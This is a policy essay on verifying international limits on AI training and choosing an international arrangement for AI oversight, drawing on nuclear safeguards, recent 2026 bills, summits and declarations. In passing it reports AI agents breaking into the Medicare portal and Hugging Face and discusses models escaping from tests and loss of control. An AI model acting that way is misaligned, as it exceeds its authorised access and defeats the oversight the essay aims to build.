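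Congress had not passed the act by 8 December 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) named it as one of three chip bills likely to join the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three chip bills. The defence bill's text came out on 8 December with tighter limits on China's access to AI chips, and the House could vote on it that week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). Congress is also considering a bill to reward whistleblowers who report illegal chip exports. The Senate passed it in May, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark R. Warner, 2026).

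Even if all these bills became law, they would not provide a way to verify a limit on training. A location check shows where a chip is, but not what it is being used for. The Chip Security Act would apply only to chips exported from the United States, so it would not cover those that Huawei makes in China or those in American data centres. China could not use it to check American developers.

### What Iraq taught nuclear inspectors

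Nuclear safeguards are the closest precedent for much of this verification. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA. Its inspectors measure the material, seal containers, install cameras and check that the amounts match the declarations. Compute accounting applies the same idea to chips.

Iraq showed how that system could fail. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear material in the 1980s and found nothing seriously wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors given much broader powers by the UN Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, the same nuclear complex where the earlier inspectors had been checking declared material.

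The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement its governing board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including nuclear research that uses no nuclear material and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already there. They can also take samples from surfaces, soil and water, which may still contain traces of uranium after someone has removed the material itself.

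An AI agreement could include most of these rights from the start. For example, inspectors would need access to undeclared buildings next to declared data centres, and to companies that supply chips and cooling equipment. They would also need a way to receive intelligence from governments, since the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies.

One of the IAEA's best tools is testing for the particles that uranium enrichment leaves behind, which can remain for years. AI inspectors would have no equivalent, because a training run leaves no physical residue once the operator has deleted the files and moved the chips. They would therefore depend more on continuous monitoring and less on finding evidence afterwards. Chips also have far more ordinary uses than enriched uranium, so finding an undeclared cluster would not show what its owner had used it for.

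A state can still refuse inspections when inspectors have stronger powers. In 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea, partly because of American satellite images. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran applied the Additional Protocol for several years and then stopped in 2021. Other states can treat a refusal as a warning, but by then the refusing state may already be close to doing what the agreement was meant to prevent.

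### The case against relying on verification

Sceptics object that inspections would help a rival country to spy. An AI data centre may contain military work and models that cost billions to develop, so governments would be reluctant to let a rival's inspectors in. Nuclear arms control handled a similar problem for decades by having the host country escort inspectors at all times. For AI, both countries could also examine every monitoring device and limit the information it sends out.

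This reply is weaker than it appears, because the checks that protect secrets best are generally the least ready. Scher and Thiergart observe that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, which would let an agreement start sooner but make verification more intrusive. The draft superintelligence treaty proposes more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. A state has the best opportunity to cheat at those sites, and the automated checks do not yet work well enough to replace inspectors.

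Hidden sites are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a determined state could conceal 10,000 to 100,000 chips, enough to reach 10²⁶ within a year. But the state would have to obtain the chips, build and power the site, and keep its workers quiet, and each task creates another chance of discovery. Building a data centre underwater might hide it from satellites, for example, but few companies know how to do this, and one of their employees might talk. Nobody yet knows the total chance of discovery, because no country has tested such a system against a real attempt to hide a site.

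The last objection is that preparation would take too long. Most of the methods that Scher and Thiergart examined need years of research. By the time they are ready, training may have become so efficient that a violation would be too small to detect from satellites and electricity records.

Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could keep an ability out of reach indefinitely. They think inspectors should concentrate on the newest and largest models, so that governments learn about dangerous abilities early and can prepare defences before they become cheap to develop. For cyberattacks, this might mean repairing vulnerable software before smaller groups can train a model that exploits it. An agreement with this aim could keep a high limit, which is much easier to check than a low one.

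States may also accept inspections for commercial reasons. The United States now blocks sales of its best chips to China partly because it cannot control their use. If inspectors could show that a Chinese customer was using the chips only for permitted work, the United States might allow some sales, which would give China better chips and Nvidia more revenue. Allowing these sales would also be a less risky first trial of inspections than a treaty, since the United States could stop selling if the checks failed, although it could not take back chips already sold.

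## Choosing an international arrangement

No international body now has the power to run even a trial of inspections. To find out what OpenAI's agent had done in the Medicare breach, such a body would have needed the right to read the company's logs, technical staff who could interpret them, and security good enough that OpenAI could hand over its records without exposing its methods to competitors. The United States would have had to be a member, because OpenAI is based there, and a refusal by the company or the US government would have had to carry consequences.

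Some tasks don't need all five of these conditions. A body that collects incident reports doesn't need access to model parameters, but it will miss many incidents if the countries that host the developers don't take part. A testing body needs access, staff and security, but it can publish useful results without the power to punish, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. Enforcement needs consequences as well. Verification between rivals needs all five, because a state that plans to cheat will exploit whichever one is missing.

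### What the existing arrangements can do

The UN has the widest membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes that session as the first AI forum to seat all 193 member states alongside companies and researchers.

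The panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise its evidence. That is reasonable for a scientific panel, but the Dialogue cannot make the recommendations instead. Camelli and de Mooij (2026) explain in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that governments exchange views there but do not negotiate, and that the UN gave it no new regular budget. The General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

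The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, began its Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) in 2023. Since February 2025 the OECD has collected voluntary reports for it from companies on how they manage risk. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) found that 24 organisations had answered the OECD's 39 questions by late November 2025. Nine were Japanese, seven were American and none was Chinese. Thirteen described practices across the whole company, ten combined those with details of particular models, and only one concentrated on models. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. A regulator could use them to learn how a company organises its safety work, but rarely to compare the tests of two models. Bogen and colleagues recommend stronger checks on whether the answers are true.

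China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has 29 founding members and will have its headquarters in Shanghai. Its aims include joint research and more equal access to AI, according to Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026). Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought WAICO had few African members and offered no clear commitments. The criticism about membership looks wrong, since AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that ten of the founders are African countries. The criticism about commitments is harder to answer, because neither the Chinese government nor the other founders have announced any power for WAICO to test models or investigate incidents.

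President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. Six governments and ten companies signed that day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The declaration stayed open to new signatories. The next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine companies and nine governments, adding Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone.

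The developers that signed the Paris Call promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promised to build ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use, the stage at which both of OpenAI's best-known breaches happened. But they set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. They committed to sharing information about incidents and to early warning systems, but left open "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks effective enforcement.

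| Arrangement | Right to access | Technical staff | Protection of secrets | Countries that host most developers | Consequences for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Dialogue | None | 40 experts who assess existing research | Little need, since the panel does not inspect companies | United States and China | None |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | None; companies describe themselves | OECD staff who publish and analyse reports | Companies choose what to disclose | United States only | None |
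| WAICO | None announced | None announced | None announced | China only | None announced |
| Paris Call | Only where "appropriate" | National institutes and outside evaluators | Signers publish only non-sensitive findings | Neither, though OpenAI and Anthropic signed | None |

Only the UN has both the United States and China as members, and it has no access to models. The Paris Call partly avoids this problem by signing up companies directly. OpenAI can promise access without waiting for the US government, but it can also withdraw that promise. The US government could also stop a company from keeping such a promise, as its export controls on Anthropic's models showed in June.

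### Five designs and what they took to build

Governments have built something like each of the main proposals before, in other fields. The durations in the table are measured from the first formal negotiation, except in the last row, where the duration is measured from the crisis.

| Design | Closest precedent | Time it took |
|---|---|---|
| Universal body under the UN | High Seas Treaty, on protecting ocean life outside national waters | Over 7 years (September 2018 to January 2026) |
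| Smaller club with market access as the reward | Montreal Protocol, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer | About 2 years (December 1986 to January 1989) |
| US–China agreement first | American–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles | 6½ years, with a break of over a year (November 1981 to June 1988) |
| Treaty with its own inspectors | Chemical Weapons Convention | About 17 years (1980 to April 1997) |
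| Linked specialised bodies | Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators | About 7 months (September 2008 to April 2009) |

The case for a universal body is fairness. Camelli and de Mooij write that the UN offers "legitimacy through inclusion and universality", and count 118 countries that existing AI governance initiatives leave out. They want member states to negotiate a single roadmap, starting with a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Norway funded their paper, and its prime minister has since signed a call for a new international institution, so their proposal is close to a government position.

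The main weakness of a universal body is that it has to seek consensus. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) warn in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London institute Chatham House, that UN negotiations risk watering down an agreement until everyone can accept it. Once a treaty exists, it can gain parties quickly. The High Seas Treaty reached 100 parties in September 2026, about a year after its sixtieth ratification, according to the High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026). But even 100 parties would achieve little on frontier AI without the United States and China.

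A club can start before every country joins. Its members would accept each other's safety tests and keep out models that had not passed. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the AI scholar Anton Leicht, who thinks an alliance built on what its members can supply could become "a stronger coalition than one based on shared values". The American-led Pax Silica partnership, which had 24 signatories by the end of June, is built this way, but it secures supply chains and does not test models.

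The Montreal Protocol gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with those that stayed out. An AI club could similarly penalize countries that race alone, which can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a situation where countries will cooperate if they trust each other to do the same. But chemical manufacturers could sell substitutes, while a company that gives up a more capable model may have nothing as profitable to sell. Trade restrictions also can't stop people from downloading open-weight models from outside the club.

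Starting with the United States and China would bring in the two most important governments first. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in their dialogue expected little from the UN without "issue-specific U.S.-China cooperation", for example on incidents involving open-weight models. At a Security Council meeting in September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The United States and China did something similar in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

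A bilateral agreement is only as durable as the relationship between the two countries. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty led to the destruction of more than 2,600 missiles, but the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. Other countries would also have to accept the effects of rules that two governments wrote for themselves.

A treaty with inspectors is the only design on the list that could meet all five conditions by itself. It has cautious official support. In September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to explore an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Asking members to "explore" is a weak request, but verification and capability thresholds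 are more specific aims than anything in the Paris Call.

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that either leading power would accept such a treaty at present. They think China cannot allow third parties to see confidential model weights and training methods, and the United States has no reason to bind its companies abroad when it could regulate them at home. Chemical weapons inspections raised a similar confidentiality problem because inspectors had to enter private factories. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the host country hide unrelated secrets if it answers the inspectors' questions another way. It also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of another, but no member did so in the first 25 years, and such a right is of limited use if governments think invoking it would be too provocative.

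The last design leaves each job with a separate organisation. The International Network could align tests, the OECD could classify incidents, and a new body could handle verification when the methods are ready. One speaker in the dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw the UN as "conductor of an orchestra". This design could start soonest, and countries could keep sharing test results during a dispute over inspections. But a case that involves several organisations may be handled by none of them. Coordination without legal power can also be slow. The Financial Stability Board has no legal power over its members, though it can review and publicise how well they apply agreed rules. Some of them were still putting parts of the 2010 bank-capital rules into law more than a decade later.

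The two fastest precedents built on earlier work. The Financial Stability Board replaced a forum founded in 1999, and the Montreal Protocol added detail to a general convention that governments had agreed in 1985. The slow precedents had to settle questions of inspection or universal membership as they went.

Delay is an especially serious problem for an AI treaty that sets a numerical limit. Suppose negotiators wrote a training-compute limit into the first draft and the treaty took seven years to enter into force. If the compute needed for a given ability halved each year, the limit would be 128 times too high by then (2⁷). If it fell tenfold each year, which was the central estimate in Epoch AI's newsletter, the limit would be ten million times too high, although nobody knows whether progress will stay that fast. Negotiators would do better to agree on who can change the limit, and how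 quickly, than to spend years on the limit itself.

### What governments want

The American position is the clearest. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports. His executive order of 2 June invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release, but rules out compulsory licensing. American officials have still taken part in international meetings. In Geneva, a White House adviser stressed adoption and economic growth, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the Paris discussions without signing the declaration.

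China supports international institutions in general and has just founded one, WAICO. It published a white paper on global governance in June, and CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster, presented WAICO that month as an answer to poorer countries' calls to narrow the digital divide. The official accounts contain much more about cooperation and access than about outside checks on Chinese developers. China's support for an organisation it leads does not show that it supports foreign inspectors.

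The EU wants common rules and has more experience of writing them than anyone else. In Geneva, it asked for an independent scientific basis for policy and warned against a race to the bottom. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed the September call, whose first demand is that companies accept compulsory testing before release. The EU has also joined Pax Silica, so it has not made cooperation with Washington conditional on safety rules.

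Lower-income countries mostly ask for capacity along with safety. In the UN's consultations before Geneva, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. That result includes rich governments, but specific texts also show demand for capacity. Kenya and South Africa signed the September call, which says oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI. A summit in Barbados in November issued the Bridgetown Call to Action, which urged more investment in the Global South's AI capacity. Participants also proposed regional pools of chips for countries to share. Poorer countries would have little reason to join an arrangement that offered them inspections but no computing power.

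These positions have not yet hardened into separate blocs. Kazakhstan is a founding member of WAICO, joined Pax Silica and signed the September call.

At the close of the Barbados summit on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. He suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

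A year is enough for a non-binding framework. China went from proposing WAICO to signing its founding agreement in slightly less than that. To be finished in a year, a binding treaty with inspectors would have to be quicker than all four treaties in the table, the fastest of which took about two years. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor would have to pursue the plan. The only UN Dialogue session due within the year lasts two days and cannot negotiate, so the General Assembly would need to open separate talks. The G20, which includes both the United States and China, is another possible venue. Britain will chair it in 2027 and, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026), wants to take international AI standards there.

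### Who would gain power from central control

Trump objects on grounds of sovereignty. A government that accepts outside oversight gives up some control over its industry, and a mistake by the overseers could delay a useful model everywhere. National rules at least let countries see what happens when one of them tries a different approach.

A second objection is that the leading companies and states would write the rules to suit themselves. If compliance cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1 percent of it, while one with revenue of $100 million would spend 10 percent. The leading companies are also well placed to influence the standards. The G7 invited executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to its June summit, and Sam Altman of OpenAI urged the Security Council meeting to support common standards for measuring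 capabilities. The world may need such standards, but if they were modelled on OpenAI's existing tests, compliance would cost OpenAI less than its competitors.

A limit on training that took effect tomorrow would also favour the states that are already ahead. The United States and China would keep their present models, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons, and other countries would find it harder to catch up. Camelli and de Mooij, who favour a strong UN role, warn that even the Dialogue could "entrench existing power dynamics", and that small states may end up negotiating with companies as well as governments.

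However, doing nothing would not protect small countries from this, because those that rely on American models already depend on decisions in Washington. Tanner and colleagues report that many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance about their access to frontier models after the US government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. An international body in which such countries had a vote could give them more influence.

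If an international body licensed models, a company that captured it could shut out competitors. A body that only checked whether states kept to an agreed limit would be less useful to such a company. Confining the checks to the largest training runs would spare small developers most of the cost. States that gave up the chance to build a frontier model could receive shared computing and full test results in return, which is close to what participants in Barbados asked for.

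### Whether it would take a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that none of these designs can advance quickly under present conditions, and that rapid progress may become possible only when inaction does governments and companies too much harm to ignore. They do not want a crisis, and they accept that limited cooperation is possible without one. They expect that a severe shock, such as a financial collapse or the loss of control over an AI system, would briefly weaken the people who now block agreement.

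Their main evidence comes from the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic. Because all three are crises, they show how governments act after a shock, but not whether governments need a shock to act. The Montreal Protocol is a counterexample. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 alarmed governments, but they agreed on binding limits before the hole had caused a disaster and before scientists had settled its cause.

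Crises also lead to less international action than the famous examples suggest. Chernobyl led to a notification treaty within five months, but governments did not adopt a general convention on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994. That convention relies on countries reviewing each other's reports and has no inspectors. After COVID-19, World Health Organization members took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement, and they postponed settling a dispute over sharing samples of dangerous pathogens.

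The events of 2026 fit the Chatham House argument fairly well. The paper came out in March, before AI agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. By September, 20 governments were citing such break-ins as a reason for international oversight, and the Paris Call followed in November. None of this was binding. The incidents may have been too mild, but that explanation makes the argument hard to test, because its supporters can say the same about any crisis that fails to produce a treaty.

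An AI crisis might make agreement harder. If an attack on a power grid appeared to come from a Chinese model, American leaders might blame Beijing and speed up their own programme. Without records that both sides trusted, neither could easily show what had happened.

Preparation is worthwhile whether or not Chatham House is right, since most of it would help in ordinary times too. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend draft treaties that governments could adopt quickly, with the unacceptable risks already defined. They also recommend giving AI institutes a formal role in a crisis, setting conditions in advance for using emergency powers, and creating private channels between governments and between technical experts.

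Governments could test parts of an international arrangement before they need it. The developers that signed the Paris Call promised to be able to shut down their models, so a regulator could ask one of them to stop every copy of an internal agent and time the shutdown. Two governments could run an exercise in which one receives a false report about the other's model, to see whether it can reach an official who can correct the report.

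### What can start without a treaty

| Task | Open to governments now | Needs a binding agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Publish results in one format, accept each other's reports, share computing | A duty to let foreign testers examine unreleased models |
| Incidents | Name contacts, agree on which events to report and how fast, run exercises | A duty to warn other states and give them a developer's records |
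| Enforcement | Buy only models that have passed an independent test, coordinate investigations | Agreed penalties for a state that protects a violator |
| Verification | Declare large data centres, invite foreign inspectors to one site | Inspections that a state cannot refuse, and a limit on training |

Most steps in the middle column need only money and a written understanding between officials. A country could take nearly all of them without American or Chinese consent, although some would require changes to domestic law. The main drawback is that a new government can abandon these arrangements as easily as an earlier one made them. A treaty is harder to leave but also harder to join. In the United States, for example, joining one normally requires the support of two-thirds of the senators who vote.

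The governments that signed the Paris Call could begin with incident reporting, because they have already agreed in principle to share information. They could promise to warn each other within 72 hours of learning that a model had escaped from a test. The promise would achieve little unless each government also required developers operating in its country to report escapes, including those that happened abroad.

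A state could offer a civilian data centre for a trial of verification methods before accepting any limit. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, when each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. In 1974 they had signed a treaty limiting the size of such tests, but they had not brought it into force, partly because they disagreed about how to verify compliance. The treaty took effect in 1990.
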